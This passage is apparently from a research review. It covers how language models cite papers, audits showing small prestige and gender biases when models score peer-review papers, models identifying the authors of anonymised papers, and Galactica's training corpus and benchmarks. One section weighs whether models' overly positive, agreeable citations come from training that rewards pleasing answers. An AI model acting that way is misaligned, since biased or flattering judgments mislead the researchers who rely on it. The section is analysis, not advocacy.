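where *m* and *w* are the shares of male-named and female-named works that a model picked when it saw them. For GPT-4o, the value was 0.042 when each gender was in the minority on its list, which means that it picked the male-named works about 9% more often. Claude Sonnet instead favoured whichever gender was in the majority, by about 4%. Telling the models not to favour men or the majority made little difference.

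These effects are small, and it is puzzling that no model showed a significant bias when half the works had men's names and half had women's, since a simple preference for men should appear there too. Whatever caused the differences, the models were responding to a broad social category that anyone can read from a name without knowing the particular scientist.

Models also favour some papers over others when they have no information about status. In *When AI Writes, Who Gets Cited?*, Alemohammad, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested models on 120 papers about a technique for training small models to imitate larger ones. They kept the titles and abstracts but invented the authors, shuffled the years and hid the citation counts. They gave eleven models from three companies 30 randomly chosen papers at a time, and each model could cite at most ten in a short review or opinion piece. The most popular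 tenth of the papers received 23 to 30% of each model's citations, compared with 15.6% if the model had chosen at random. The models largely favoured the same papers, with an average correlation of 0.65.

Eight human experts who did 53 of the same tasks showed no such favourites. The tenth of papers they picked most often received 18.9% of their citations, almost exactly the 18.7% expected by chance in this smaller set. This comparison is limited because one expert did 41 of the tasks, and picking papers carelessly would produce the same result as having no favourites.

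The models may have memorized which papers scientists cite and identified them from their abstracts. Rewording the abstracts hardly changed GPT-5 mini's preferences, so if it had memorized the papers, it must have memorized their ideas rather than their wording. Or the models may share a preference for a certain kind of paper, since they favoured work on core methods over applications. Alemohammad and colleagues leave open which explanation is correct.

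The models still concentrated their citations on a few papers when choosing among ones they had written themselves, which no scientist had ever cited, so fame can't be the only cause. But they no longer agreed on which papers to favour. Their agreement about the real papers may therefore have come partly from reputation, although machine-written papers may also just be harder to tell apart.

### Frequency, best guesses and agreeableness

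A model can favor famous works without understanding fame. Authors mention these works more often, so they appear more often in training data and models recall them better, as Niimi's results suggest. A low temperature, the setting that controls how randomly a model chooses words, can exaggerate this preference. Liu and colleagues set it to zero, so each model gave roughly its most likely answer. Suppose that authors filling a certain kind of gap cite one famous work 40% of the time and twelve lesser-known works 5% of the time each. A model that had learned these proportions perfectly would have the lowest possible training loss, but at temperature zero it would cite the famous work every time.

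A model can therefore have learned more about citing habits than its best guess shows. *Galactica* (2022), for instance, reports that the overall distribution of a science model's predicted citations moved closer to the actual distribution as model size increased.

Choosing the most likely intent for each gap could also explain some of the shortage of contrasting citations, because that intent is seldom contrast. But human authors support other work only slightly more often than they contrast with it, so a model that always chose the most likely intent should also write too few supporting citations. Five of the six models wrote too many, so something else must have raised the number.

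The cause could be the rest of the training text, since models learn from all of science and open criticism may be rarer in many fields than in language processing. Liu and colleagues add that scientists criticize politely and that famous papers may appear mostly in favourable contexts. A model that cited a famous work would then tend to write something favourable about it.

The other main candidate explanation is later training, if raters prefer agreeable answers. The models labeled even more of their citations as supporting than the judge did. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, the figures were 75% and 38%. This gap is limited evidence of agreeableness, because nobody asked the human authors to label their citations, and they might have been generous too. Flattering the user also doesn't explain the pattern well. The user is in effect the paper's author, who would presumably enjoy seeing rival methods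 criticized, but the models' sentences are better described as positive about everybody.

The least likely explanation is that the models didn't know about recent rivals. When Liu and colleagues let GPT-5.1 search the web, it drew a contrast in 10.2% of a sample of gaps, compared with 10.9% without search. But all six models had already been trained as assistants, so the experiment cannot separate the effects of the training text from the effects of later training.

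Relative to their own averages, the models wrote far more contrasting citations than humans did in sections headed "Limitations", and fewer in discussion sections, where authors have to argue the point themselves. This could be an assistant's habit of criticizing only when asked, or an association between a heading and the words that usually follow it, which a model could learn from papers alone.

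## Author names, institutions and the scores that language models give papers

In He's experiment, invented author names slightly changed which references models picked. Names can also change the score a model gives to a whole paper. Researchers test this with an audit, a method borrowed from hiring studies in which employers receive identical résumés under different names. They give a model the same paper many times, change only the author's name, university or record, and compare the scores. An employer might notice a second copy of a résumé, but a model normally has no memory of earlier requests, so researchers can repeat the comparison many times.

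### Harvard against Bridgewater State

*Prestige over merit* (Howell, Wang and colleagues, 2026; first released in 2025) had OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini review ten papers from the journal *PNAS*. Each paper appeared under every combination of 40 invented names and four real universities. To limit the effect of geography, the audit matched Harvard with Bridgewater State University, about 30 miles away, and Stanford with California State University, Stanislaus, about 90 miles away. The model answered five questions about each combination, some as an editor and some as a specialist reviewer, and repeated this 50 times. Including some runs that named no author, it gave 402,500 answers.

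The less prestigious universities lowered the editor's quality scores by 1.0% and the reviewer's by 0.6%, which is less than a point for a paper that would otherwise get 80 out of 100. The reviewer recommended rejection in about 7.2% of cases instead of 6.7%, a difference that was only just significant (P = 0.045). The editor's rejections hardly changed. The drop in the editor's scores is the best-supported result, because it remained significant after correction for the large number of tests. It ranged from 0.5% in the physical sciences to 1.7% in the social sciences.

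Howell and colleagues give more prominence to a bigger number. When the model saw any author at all, it recommended rejection 1.7 percentage points less often, a fall of about a quarter. But only 500 of the reviewer's 80,500 recommendations came from runs without an author, and 41 of those were rejections. The standard error of that rejection rate is

√(0.082 × 0.918 / 500) ≈ 0.012

or 1.2 points, so the difference could easily be chance. The published standard error is only 0.35 points, but the method behind it needs many author names in each group, and the blinded group has none.

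The editor's scores were 0.2% lower for women's papers than for men's, and 0.2% to 0.3% lower for Black authors' papers than for white authors'. In the clearest gender result, women's rate of rejection recommendations, relative to that of men at the same universities, was 1.6 percentage points higher at the less prestigious universities than at Harvard and Stanford.

The researchers also had another OpenAI model, GPT-4.1 nano, write 8,000 CVs for the same invented people. It gave those at the less prestigious universities about a quarter as many citations. The odds of having tenure were 26 times as high at Harvard and Stanford, although in reality tenure is more common at universities that do less research. It gave tenure to 31% of the women and 55% of the men, while the national figures are 41% and 54%. These stereotypes are strong, but the reviews contain only faint traces of them. Howell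 and colleagues suggest that later training has reduced models' bias about gender and race but has not targeted prestige. The reviews and the CVs came from different models, so the contrast is only suggestive.

### Nine models and their finer ratings

*Justice in Judgment* (Macharla Vasu, Sheth and colleagues, 2025) tested nine models on 252 papers submitted to the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a large machine-learning conference that had accepted half of them. Each paper carried one invented author at a time, either from one of eight highly ranked institutions, such as MIT and Cambridge, or from one of eight lower-ranked ones, such as Savannah State University and the University of Lagos. The researchers compared every rating a paper received under a highly ranked institution with every rating it received under a lower-ranked one.

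They used two kinds of rating. The stated rating is the whole number from 1 to 10 that the model writes. The finer rating uses the probability *p*(*r*) that the model gives to each possible number *r*:

finer rating = Σ *r* × *p*(*r*)

Suppose a model gives 7 a probability of 0.60 and 6 a probability of 0.40 when the author is at MIT, and 0.57 and 0.43 when the author is in Lagos. It writes 7 both times, but the finer ratings are 6.60 and 6.57. The table shows how often each group won among the papers the conference accepted. The finer rating was available only for the seven open models, and the table includes four of them.

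| Model | Stated: higher-ranked wins | Stated: lower-ranked wins | Stated: tie | Finer: higher-ranked wins | Finer: lower-ranked wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite | 25.2% | 7.4% | 67.4% | – | – |
| QwQ 32B | 22.7% | 9.8% | 67.5% | 49.8% | 29.6% |
| GPT-4o mini | 15.3% | 6.2% | 78.5% | – | – |
| Mistral Small | 14.0% | 5.5% | 80.5% | 65.3% | 29.8% |
| Ministral 8B | 4.3% | 1.5% | 94.2% | 68.6% | 26.6% |
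| Llama 3.1 70B | 1.7% | 1.1% | 97.2% | 56.8% | 27.7% |

All nine models favoured the highly ranked institutions. In Ministral's results, these institutions' share of wins rises from 4.3% with the stated rating to 68.6% with the finer one, mostly because the finer rating breaks ties. They won 2.9 times as often as the lower-ranked institutions with the stated rating and 2.6 times as often with the finer one. This ratio was lower with the finer rating in five of the seven open models. Macharla Vasu and colleagues see a hidden bias in results such as Ministral's and suggest that later training masks it. The finer ratings are good evidence that the preference is consistent, but they do not show that a small stated preference hides a large one, because a lead of 0.01 counts as a win.

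The preference could still affect decisions. With a cutoff based on the conference's acceptance rate, Gemini would have accepted 17 more of the 252 papers when they were attributed to highly ranked institutions than when they were attributed to lower-ranked ones.

Several of the lower-ranked universities are in Africa, so part of the effect might be due to country. *Institutional Prestige as Geographic Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) criticizes earlier audits for not varying prestige and country separately. But country can't explain the whole effect. With Gemini, the Technical University of Munich won 26% of its comparisons with the lower-ranked group, while Rostock, also in Germany, won 11% of its comparisons with the higher-ranked group. For Peking and Henan universities, both in China, the figures were 26% and 8%.

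An author's personal record often mattered more than their institution. GPT-4o mini rated an author with 100 publications in leading venues above one with none in 35% to 52% of comparisons, and almost never did the reverse. Most models also preferred a senior researcher to an undergraduate. Gemini preferred the senior researcher in 40% to 48% of comparisons, but Llama 3.1 70B did so in at most 10%.

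Gender had less consistent effects. Mistral Small favoured women, and Gemini favoured men in some comparisons. GPT-4o mini slightly favoured women, but gave them slightly lower scores when it acted as an editor in the audit by Howell and colleagues. Such small effects probably depend on the prompt and the papers as much as on the model.

Some models' reviews mentioned the institution. QwQ, which writes out its reasoning before it answers, called an affiliation with Carnegie Mellon "a good sign". In a few cases it seemed to compensate for low status. When a paper was attributed to Savannah State, its output raised the possibility that this was the authors' first submission to a leading conference, and it gave the paper an 8. It gave the same paper a 7 when the institution was MIT. Macharla Vasu and colleagues suspect that training for fairness causes such overcompensation.

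QwQ's comments are a poor guide to its scores, however. It wrote that Savannah State "might not be a top institution, but that shouldn't affect the review", and gave the paper a 7. The same paper got an 8 when attributed to Tsinghua University. QwQ made the same remark about another paper and also gave it a 7, one point more than when that paper was attributed to ETH Zurich. If models' ratings vary a little at random, some papers will score higher under lower-ranked institutions even if the models aren't compensating for rank.

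A newer audit seems to contradict both of these. In *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?*, Alharbi (2026) had two open models review 165 papers submitted to ICLR in 2026 and concluded that author identity made no difference. The models' average scores were 7.44 and 7.13 with prestigious affiliations and 7.38 and 7.08 with obscure ones, gaps of 0.8% and 0.7%. Howell and colleagues found gaps of about the same size with far more runs, so the two studies' results are more alike than their conclusions. The obscure universities were invented, so the models could not have learned that they rank low. The models also barely distinguished good papers from bad. From the text alone, they gave every group of papers an average between 7.0 and 7.2, while human averages ran from 3.4 for clear rejections to 6.8 for clear acceptances.

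### A Nobel laureate and a novice

Human reviewers can be swayed much more. *Nobel and novice* (Huber, Inoua and colleagues, 2022) describes an experiment with a finance paper by Vernon Smith, who won the Nobel prize in economics in 2002, and Sabiou Inoua, an early-career researcher. Smith had about 54,000 citations and Inoua had 42, but both worked at Chapman University, so their institution could not explain any difference in the reviews. The editor of the journal they submitted the paper to invited 3,299 researchers to review it and received 534 reports.

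For the main comparison, the invitation named no author, so the name could not affect who agreed to review. Reviewers then saw the manuscript with Smith's name, Inoua's name or neither.

| Name on the manuscript | Recommended rejection | Recommended acceptance or minor revision |
|---|---|---|
| Smith | 22.6% | 58.8% |
| None | 48.2% | 23.6% |
| Inoua | 65.4% | 9.9% |

Reviewers who saw Smith's name also thought the data supported the conclusions better, though the data were the same. Huber and colleagues attribute this to a halo effect, in which a good impression of a person spreads to everything connected with them. They think the reviewers were unlikely to be doing a friend a favour, since few would have known Smith personally and he would never learn who they were.

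Human reviewers' rejection rates differed by 43 percentage points between Smith and Inoua, while GPT-4o-mini's differed by half a point between prestigious and less prestigious universities. These gaps can't be used to judge whether the model is fairer than people, because the studies tested different things. Huber and colleagues compared extremes of personal fame on a single paper that divided reviewers, whereas Howell and colleagues used published papers that the model rarely rejected under any name. A proper comparison would require people and models to review the same unpublished papers under the same names.

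### Whether prestige is a fair clue

A reviewer might defend paying attention to prestige. Reading a paper gives only an imperfect idea of its quality, and if papers from Harvard are better on average, the name adds information. In a simple statistical model, the best estimate is

λ × (impression from reading) + (1 − λ) × (average quality of papers from that university)

where λ is close to 1 for a reader who judges papers accurately. Suppose λ is 0.8 and Harvard's papers are on average 5 points better out of 100. Two identical papers should then get scores one point apart.

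Howell and colleagues reply that the content was identical in their audit, so the university's name carried no information about the paper. This is true, because they assigned the names themselves, but the model had no way to detect that. They also point out that the model had no queue of rival papers or limited journal space, which might justify a preference for prestigious laboratories. The calculation above doesn't depend on either. Holding the content constant proves that the name caused the change in score, but not that the change was unreasonable, and a penalty of less than a point is about what the example predicts.

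A better objection is that what the model has learned about universities may be wrong, as the CVs with their reversed pattern of tenure suggest. Another is that even an accurate average is unfair to individuals, since an excellent paper from Bridgewater State would lose points because of other people's papers. Double-blind review, in which reviewers and authors do not know each other's names, is meant to prevent this.

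In *Bias at the Borderline*, Ibrahim, Rahwan and Zaki (2026) tried to separate bias from information in human decisions. They studied 10,416 ICLR submissions that senior reviewers had to decide on because the scores were close to the acceptance threshold. At equal scores, the acceptance rate was 0.5 to 1.6 percentage points lower for papers without an author from one of the top 25 computer science institutions. If the senior reviewers were holding these papers to a higher standard, both the accepted and the rejected ones should have done better afterwards than other papers that received the same decision. The researchers found no reliable sign of this in citations, novelty or where rejected papers eventually appeared, across 27 planned comparisons that also covered authors' country and gender.

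Ibrahim and colleagues do not take this as proof of fairness. Review at ICLR is double-blind, but authors may post their papers online beforehand. The gap was 3.4 points for papers whose authors could be identified from such a preprint and 0.2 points for the rest. One explanation is that senior reviewers worked out who the authors were despite the blinding and used prestige as a fairly accurate clue, which the test would not detect.

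### Recognizing authors without their names

Howell and colleagues recommend hiding authors' identities from models. They argue that this should be easier than hiding them from people, because a model has only the text it is given. But after they removed the names from the ten papers, GPT-4o-mini still identified who had written six of them. The papers had come out after its training data ended, but preprints and news coverage had circulated earlier. The researchers had to alter the titles and abstracts until the model could no longer identify the authors.

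A program can also identify authors of papers it has never seen. Bauersfeld, Romero and colleagues (2022), in *Cracking Double-Blind Review*, trained a small network on arXiv preprints by 2,070 researchers, with about 100 papers for each. They then tested whether it could name an author of each new paper by the same people. A random guess would be right about once in 2,000 tries.

| What the network received | Papers attributed correctly |
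|---|---|
| Whole text and names of cited authors | 73.4% |
| Whole text only | 70.0% |
| First 512 words and names of cited authors | 60.5% |
| Names of cited authors only | 54.3% |
| The same, without self-citations | 43.3% |

The most striking result is in the fourth row, where a list of the surnames a paper cites was enough to identify one of its authors more than half the time. Removing self-citations, the usual advice for anonymous submissions, lowered that rate only a little. Researchers evidently cite a distinctive set of people. Much of what still identifies them is probably subject matter, since few people work on any one narrow problem.

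Gloire and Mitra (2026), in *Large Language Models Threaten Double-blind Review*, tried to keep subject matter from giving away a paper's author by listing the real author with four others from the same field. From titles and abstracts alone, the open model Qwen2.5-72B picked the right one 42% of the time. Twenty graduate researchers were right 11% of the time, which Gloire and Mitra present as nearly a fourfold advantage for the model. But random guessing among five names would be right 20% of the time, so the human result is oddly low, perhaps because many participants gave several candidates equal confidence. Chance is therefore a better baseline than the human score, and the model did about twice as well as chance.

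Even this advantage may depend on how well the other candidates match. When Gloire and Mitra drew them from a database that gave closer matches, the models shortlisted an average of 2.78 of the five names and included the real author 51% of the time. Random shortlists of that length would include the author 56% of the time. By this measure, the models could identify an abstract's field but could not pick out its author from other specialists in that field.

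Stronger models do much better. In the tests by Desai and colleagues, Claude Opus 5.5 often needed only the title and abstract, without a list of candidates.

None of these experiments measured status directly. A model that recognizes an author may also associate the name with an institution and a level of fame, but nobody seems to have tested whether recognizing authors changes the scores it gives. Researchers could test this by having a model score anonymous papers whose authors it can name, rewording each paper until the model can no longer name the author, and having it score the new version. If papers by famous authors lost more points than papers by obscure ones, recognizing the authors had affected the original scores.

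### Men, women and positive words

Gender is much harder to infer from style. In *Gender differences in how scientists present the importance of their research*, Lerchenmueller, Sorenson and Jena (2019) searched the titles and abstracts of 101,720 clinical articles for 25 positive words, such as "novel" and "excellent", and guessed each author's gender from their first name. After adjustment for journal, year and field, at least one of the words appeared in 10.9% of articles whose first and last authors were both women and in 12.2% of the others. In the most prominent clinical journals, the figures were 10.7% and 12.9%.

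Across 6.2 million life science articles generally, the difference almost disappeared (11.4% against 11.5%). The abstract describes the results in this larger sample as similar, but that is true only of its high-impact journals. Clinical articles with positive words received 9.4% more citations, but as with hype, the words may not be the cause.

Women were both first and last author of 17% of the clinical articles. If a model knows only that an abstract contains one of the positive words, the probability of such a pair becomes

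0.17 × 0.109 / (0.17 × 0.109 + 0.83 × 0.122) ≈ 0.155

So the word lowers the probability from 17% to 15.5%. A model could combine many such clues, but these words alone reveal very little about any one author.

More recent work, including Qiu and colleagues' study of grant applications, supports the same conclusion but doesn't make the clue much stronger. Yang and Zhang mention a 2023 study that linked authors' gender to uncertain words such as "may" and found that editors reduce the difference. Readers' reactions may also differ by gender. According to *Unintended Negative Impacts of Promotional Language in Patent Evaluation* (2026), male patent examiners approved more applications than female ones, and the gap grew from 1.95 to 2.50 percentage points as promotional words rose from none to 0.5% of the text. Both groups still reacted negatively to such words overall.

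### Learned from papers or from rankings

The audits show that models, like human reviewers, give prestigious authors better marks. QwQ's remarks about Carnegie Mellon and the tests with anonymous papers add some evidence of recognizing, since the models picked out a social signal. The experiments are not evidence of inferring or using, because no model had to explain why an author would mention Harvard or decide whether mentioning it would impress a particular editor.

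These studies also cannot show where models learned which universities are prestigious. A model could learn it from papers, which list their authors' institutions and often name the journal, or equally from league tables, news stories and forums for applicants, all of which would rank MIT above Savannah State. The invented CVs hint at sources other than papers, because research papers rarely state who has tenure. But a model might also just associate people at famous universities with more of everything.

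Researchers could use invented universities to separate the effects of papers and web pages. They could further train one copy of a model on papers in which scientists from University A publish in leading journals and those from University B publish in obscure ones, and a second copy on web pages that rank A above B. If the first copy then scored the same paper higher when it was attributed to A than to B, that would show that papers are enough to teach a model the ranking, though not that existing models learned their rankings of real universities from papers.

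## Galactica: what a model trained mostly on papers knew about people

Nobody seems to have trained two large models that differ only in whether their training text included scientific papers. The closest substitute is Galactica, a language model that Meta trained mostly on papers in 2022. Its largest version had 120 billion parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts, which made it comparable in size to the big general models of the time. Meta built it to help scientists find and organize what they know, not to find out what papers teach about people. Comparing it with general models is therefore at best a natural experiment, because nobody controlled what else differed between them.

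Unlike the models in the studies of spin and citations, Galactica was not trained further on human ratings, so if it favoured famous papers or understood an indirect answer, it had learned to do so from text.

### The training text

The model's paper, *Galactica*, breaks down the 106 billion tokens like this.

| Source | Share of tokens | Tokens | Documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific papers and abstracts | 83.0% | 88 billion | 48 million |
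| Computer code | 6.9% | 7 billion | 2 million |
| Reference material, mostly Wikipedia | 6.5% | 7 billion | 8 million |
| Scientific databases | 2.0% | 2 billion | 2 million |
| Selected web pages | 1.0% | 1 billion | 900,000 |
| Training prompts | 0.3% | 400 million | 1.3 million |
| Other | 0.2% | 200 million | 20,000 |

Training went through this text slightly more than four times, for a total of 450 billion tokens.

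Preprints from arXiv, which covers mainly physics, mathematics and computer science, supplied about 40% of the tokens from papers. Another 26% came from PubMed Central. About 40 million of the 48 million documents were abstracts without the full text. These made up only a tenth of the tokens from papers, but researchers have counted most of the spin and hype in abstracts.

Meta's researchers kept cited authors' names in Galactica's training text by replacing each citation with the cited work's title and its first author's surname, between two special markers. To predict the words after the opening marker, Galactica had to predict whom the authors had credited.

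The researchers were choosier about one large source, the full papers from the search engine Semantic Scholar. Citing "quality concerns" rather than safety, they dropped papers in psychology, business, art, economics, geography, history, political science, philosophy and sociology. They also dropped journals with words such as "law", "politics" or "religion" in their names, and journals with a low approximate impact factor:

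citations to the journal's papers / number of papers in the journal

A journal had to score at least 1, so whether a paper entered the training text depended partly on how often other scientists had cited the journal. Since papers with significant results attract more citations, this filter could also favour positive findings. But the threshold was low, because the Galactica paper mentions no time limit on the citations, and only quite obscure journals would fail when their papers have had years to collect one citation each.

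These filters also applied only to the Semantic Scholar papers, which made up 18 billion tokens, or 17% of the corpus. PubMed Central contains many psychology and psychiatry papers, and Meta included 55,000 documents from OSF, a repository popular with psychologists and social scientists. The 21 million abstracts from PubMed probably included some of the studies that count spin in clinical trials, so Galactica could learn about spin from descriptions of it as well as from examples.

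### Exams and language tests

Meta tested Galactica on MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exams in 57 subjects, and on 57 tasks from BIG-bench, a large set of language tests. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on the exams and tasks most relevant to knowledge about people. OPT is an earlier general model from Meta, and BLOOM is an open general model of about the same size. The figures for Chinchilla, a general model from DeepMind, come from its own paper, *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022).

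| Test | Galactica (120 billion parameters) | Chinchilla (70 billion) | OPT (175 billion) | BLOOM (176 billion) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-school psychology exam | 74.3 | 86.6 | 25.5 | 36.9 |
| Sociology exam | 72.6 | 91.0 | 26.4 | 29.9 |
| Marketing exam | 76.5 | 89.7 | 32.5 | 41.0 |
| Public relations exam | 53.6 | 73.6 | 34.5 | 30.0 |
| Implicatures | 69.9 | 75.0 | 49.6 | 53.7 |
| Intent recognition | 89.5 | 92.8 | 79.2 | 89.5 |
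| Irony identification | 59.6 | 73.0 | 49.5 | 63.6 |
| Moral permissibility | 49.7 | 57.3 | 54.4 | 57.0 |
| Understanding fables | 20.1 | 60.3 | 19.6 | 24.9 |

All these models are far behind current ones, so the comparisons matter more than the scores. Guessing would earn 25% on the exams. Galactica clearly knew a good deal of textbook psychology and sociology, although Meta had dropped both fields from one of the model's main sources. It had not simply memorized the questions. The researchers found that only one of the 545 psychology questions, one of the 201 sociology questions and none of those in marketing or public relations shared a run of 13 words with the training text.

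Chinchilla still did much better. Part of the reason is that DeepMind spent more on its training. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), the number of arithmetic operations needed to train a model is about

C ≈ 6 × N × D

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. That comes to 3.2 × 10²³ operations for Galactica and 5.9 × 10²³ for Chinchilla, which learned from 1.4 trillion tokens.

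That does not fully explain why Galactica lagged behind Chinchilla, because the gap varied by subject. Galactica scored an average of 18 points lower on the 16 exams in fields that Meta had dropped, from sociology to high-school geography, but only 10 points lower on eight exams in biology, medicine and nutrition. Among the 16, it beat Chinchilla only on econometrics, which is largely mathematics.

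The larger gap in subjects about people fits the idea that a model learns less about people if developers leave the fields that study them out of its training data. But Galactica's corpus also had almost no news, fiction or ordinary web pages, and a general model can learn a lot of history and politics from those. The exam results cannot show which omission mattered more.

### Indirect answers and simple commands

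In the implicature test, someone answers a yes-or-no question indirectly, and the model has to decide whether the answer means yes or no. If Anna asks Ben whether he is coming to the party and he replies that he has an exam in the morning, he probably means no. Papers contain few everyday exchanges like this, although scientists also imply things, as Watson and Crick did when they hinted at a copying mechanism.

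Galactica got 70% of these right, while OPT did no better than a coin toss. Galactica also beat DeepMind's Gopher, a general model with 280 billion parameters, which got 62%. A smaller Galactica with 30 billion parameters, trained on the same corpus, got 59%, so the larger one learned more from the same text. These scores are the strongest sign in the results that a model can learn something about what people mean from a corpus with very little conversation in it.

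It is less clear how much else follows from that. *On Emergent Social World Models* (2026) points out that in humans, overlapping parts of the brain support theory of mind and understanding what a speaker implies. A similar link in language models is therefore plausible, but a model could also learn, without representing Ben's wishes, that mentioning an exam after an invitation usually means no.

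In the intent recognition task, the model sorts commands to a voice assistant into types, such as playing music or booking a restaurant. This tests understanding of motives less than the name suggests. All the models did well, and BLOOM tied with Galactica. Galactica scored 49.7% on the moral permissibility test, in which the model judges whether an action is acceptable. Even Chinchilla scored only 57%, so Galactica's result is weak evidence of what its training text taught it.

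The fables task is more revealing. The model has to pick the moral of a short story, which requires following what the characters want and what happens to them. Galactica scored 20%, Gopher 40% and Chinchilla 60%, so Galactica's lead over Gopher on implicatures did not extend to stories.

### OPT as a yardstick

Meta's paper emphasizes that Galactica beat OPT and BLOOM on BIG-bench overall, with a weighted average of 48.7% against 43.4% and 42.6%, and calls this surprising for a specialist model. But OPT is easy to beat. It did about as well as guessing in psychology and sociology. It scored 0% on the jurisprudence exam, where guessing would score about 25%, probably because it didn't give answers in the form the test required.

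The form of a test can greatly change a model's score. *OLMES* (Gu, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024) collected published results for the same models on ARC-Challenge, a set of difficult school science questions. Llama 2 13B's scores ranged from 48.8% to 67.6%. It scored higher when it had to choose a lettered option than when researchers compared the probabilities it assigned to each full answer. Weaker models often cannot handle the lettered format.

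Galactica's training text included about 257,000 multiple-choice prompts and 36,000 yes-or-no prompts. Meta's researchers made the comparison fairer by leaving the BIG-bench prompt style out of them, but practice with one style of question can still help with another. Galactica's 20-point lead over OPT on implicatures is therefore partly due to its practice with test questions.

OPT, like most large models of the time, was also trained on too little text for its size. *Agentic Large Language Models* gives DeepMind's rule of thumb as about 20 tokens per parameter. OPT needed 3.5 trillion tokens by this rule, more than ten times what it got. Galactica had a smaller shortfall, since it needed 2.4 trillion and got 450 billion.

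Chinchilla is the better comparison because it was trained on enough text, and it beat Galactica on every test in the table. But the two models differ in so many other ways that we cannot attribute Chinchilla's lead to learning from novels and web pages rather than papers.

### What an exam cannot measure

The exams test knowledge about people as textbooks present it. A student can define the halo effect in a psychology exam and still fail to notice it when reviewers praise a Nobel laureate's paper. Similarly, Galactica's 74% in psychology is no evidence that it could recognize spin in an abstract, let alone explain why an author put it there.

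The exams are even less informative about persuasion. Each question has one correct option, so answering it doesn't involve persuading anyone. Public relations is the subject closest to persuasion, and Galactica got about 59 of its 110 questions right, compared with Chinchilla's 81. But even a perfect score would only have shown that a model knew the theories. A test of persuasion would require a model to write for different readers, which Meta did not have Galactica do.

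The Galactica paper offers some evidence that the model could reproduce persuasive forms. It includes the beginning of a literature survey that Galactica wrote on self-supervised learning, a way of training models without human labels. The introduction starts with the success of deep learning, turns to the problem that existing methods need large amounts of expensive labelled data, and then presents self-supervised learning, which "has emerged as a way of overcoming this issue". This closely follows the three moves Swales described, which are to establish a territory, identify a gap and fill it. The survey also credits Geoffrey Hinton, one of the most famous people in the field, and dates Rich Caruana's work on multi-task learning to 2017, twenty years after his best-known paper on it.

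Meta's researchers chose which outputs to print, so they don't show how well Galactica usually wrote. The rhetorical moves are also so common in introductions that a model can copy them without understanding why authors make them.

### Stereotypes

Meta also tested Galactica for stereotype bias. CrowS-Pairs consists of 1,508 pairs of sentences, one more stereotyped than the other, and the score is the percentage of pairs in which the model gives the more stereotyped sentence a higher probability. A model with no bias either way would score 50. Galactica scored 60.5, OPT 69.5 and a version of OpenAI's GPT-3 67.2. On a second test, StereoSet, the stereotype scores were 56.2 for Galactica, 59.9 for OPT and 60.8 for GPT-3.

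The researchers suggest that a scientific corpus contains fewer stereotypes than OPT's corpus, which drew heavily on Reddit, and that seems likely. A poorer grasp of ordinary sentences doesn't explain the difference, because StereoSet also measures how often a model rates a sensible sentence as more likely than an irrelevant one, and Galactica scored about the same as OPT on this (75.0 and 74.8).

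Low scores on these tests are usually good news, since they suggest that a model is less likely to treat people unfairly. They may also mean that the model knows less about people, because anyone who wants to predict or exploit widely held beliefs, including stereotypes, has to know them. On gender, Galactica scored 51.9 and OPT scored 65.7, but the test cannot show whether Galactica had learned little about which gender stereotypes are common or had learned them without preferring them.

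The exceptions were sexual orientation (77.4 for Galactica, 78.6 for OPT) and age (69.0 and 67.8). Medical papers often discuss both in connection with disease, which might explain why training on science did not help in these categories. But both are a small part of the test, so the exceptions could also be due to chance.

### Popular papers and model size

Predicting citations was one of Galactica's main purposes. The researchers took 1,869 citations from papers they had kept out of training, gave the model the text before each one, and had it name the cited work. The smallest version, with 125 million parameters, was right 7.1% of the time and the largest 36.6%.

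They also checked whether the model leaned towards popular papers. For each predicted and each real reference, they counted how often the paper appeared in the corpus, then calculated the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance between the two sets of counts:

D = max over k of | F_model(k) − F_authors(k) |

Here F(k) is the share of citations that go to papers with at most k appearances. Suppose 30% of the authors' citations go to papers that appear fewer than ten times, but only 10% of the model's do. Then D is at least 0.2. Small models cited popular papers too often. D shrank as the models grew, but even at 120 billion parameters the model still favored popular papers somewhat.

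A model can have a small D and still cite the wrong papers. If it gave all the correct references but attached them to the wrong sentences, D would be zero and its accuracy close to zero. Galactica improved on both measures, so it was learning more than the overall proportions.

A separate test fits the explanation that models name famous works because they recall frequently mentioned titles better. The researchers asked a version with 6.7 billion parameters for the papers that introduced 1,705 machine-learning methods. For papers mentioned only once in the corpus, the model gave the correct title 14% of the time and made one up 55% of the time. For papers mentioned at least 500 times, it was right 79% of the time and never made up a title. A larger model presumably remembers more of the rare titles, which would explain why larger models leaned less toward famous works.

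Later general models still favour famous works, even though many of these models are probably larger than Galactica, so size alone does not seem to solve the problem. Galactica had the advantage of citations in a fixed format, with titles attached. But its smaller versions show that a model can acquire a bias towards famous works without any training on human ratings. Meta's researchers used Galactica to suggest citations missing from their own paper, which may have introduced a little of that bias into its reference list.

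### Other sources of human knowledge

It is difficult to credit papers with any of these results, because 17% of the training text came from other sources. Wikipedia supplied five billion tokens, and its articles cover wars, celebrities, the plots of novels and the psychology of persuasion. Another billion came from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites. Meta kept only the sites on scientific and technical subjects, but these included cognitive science, economics and academic life. On the academic site, researchers ask for advice about supervisors, reviewers and authorship disputes. If Galactica learned why a scientist might add an undeserving co-author, it could easily have learned it there.

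The web pages came from about 200 scientific and reference sites that the researchers picked by hand, along with PDFs from university websites. Such pages are probably drier than the average web page, but universities also publish press releases.

The training prompts were the smallest of these sources and possibly the most important. Most concern chemistry, but they also include 29,502 reading-comprehension questions from English exams, many about stories, and 9,644 questions from a test of common sense. Another 18,246 are dialogues in which one person tells another about a topic, and 495 come from conversations between students and their academic advisers. The dialogues account for less than one token in 20,000, but they resemble the implicature test far more than papers do, and Galactica was trained on them about four times.

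Meta's researchers concede that they did not separate the effect of the prompts from that of the scientific text. They could have tested this by training one of the smaller versions without the prompts. If a model with 30 billion parameters had still scored 59% on implicatures without them, the prompts would have been a much less likely explanation.

### A controlled comparison on web pages

In *Organize the Web*, Wettig, Lo and colleagues (2025) varied only the training text. They used a classifier to sort 200 billion tokens of web pages into 24 topics, such as "Science & Technology" and "Social Life", and separately into 24 formats, such as tutorials and academic writing. They looked for the mixture of topics that would most improve a model's results on MMLU and on HellaSwag, a test of common sense in which the model picks the most plausible continuation of a passage.

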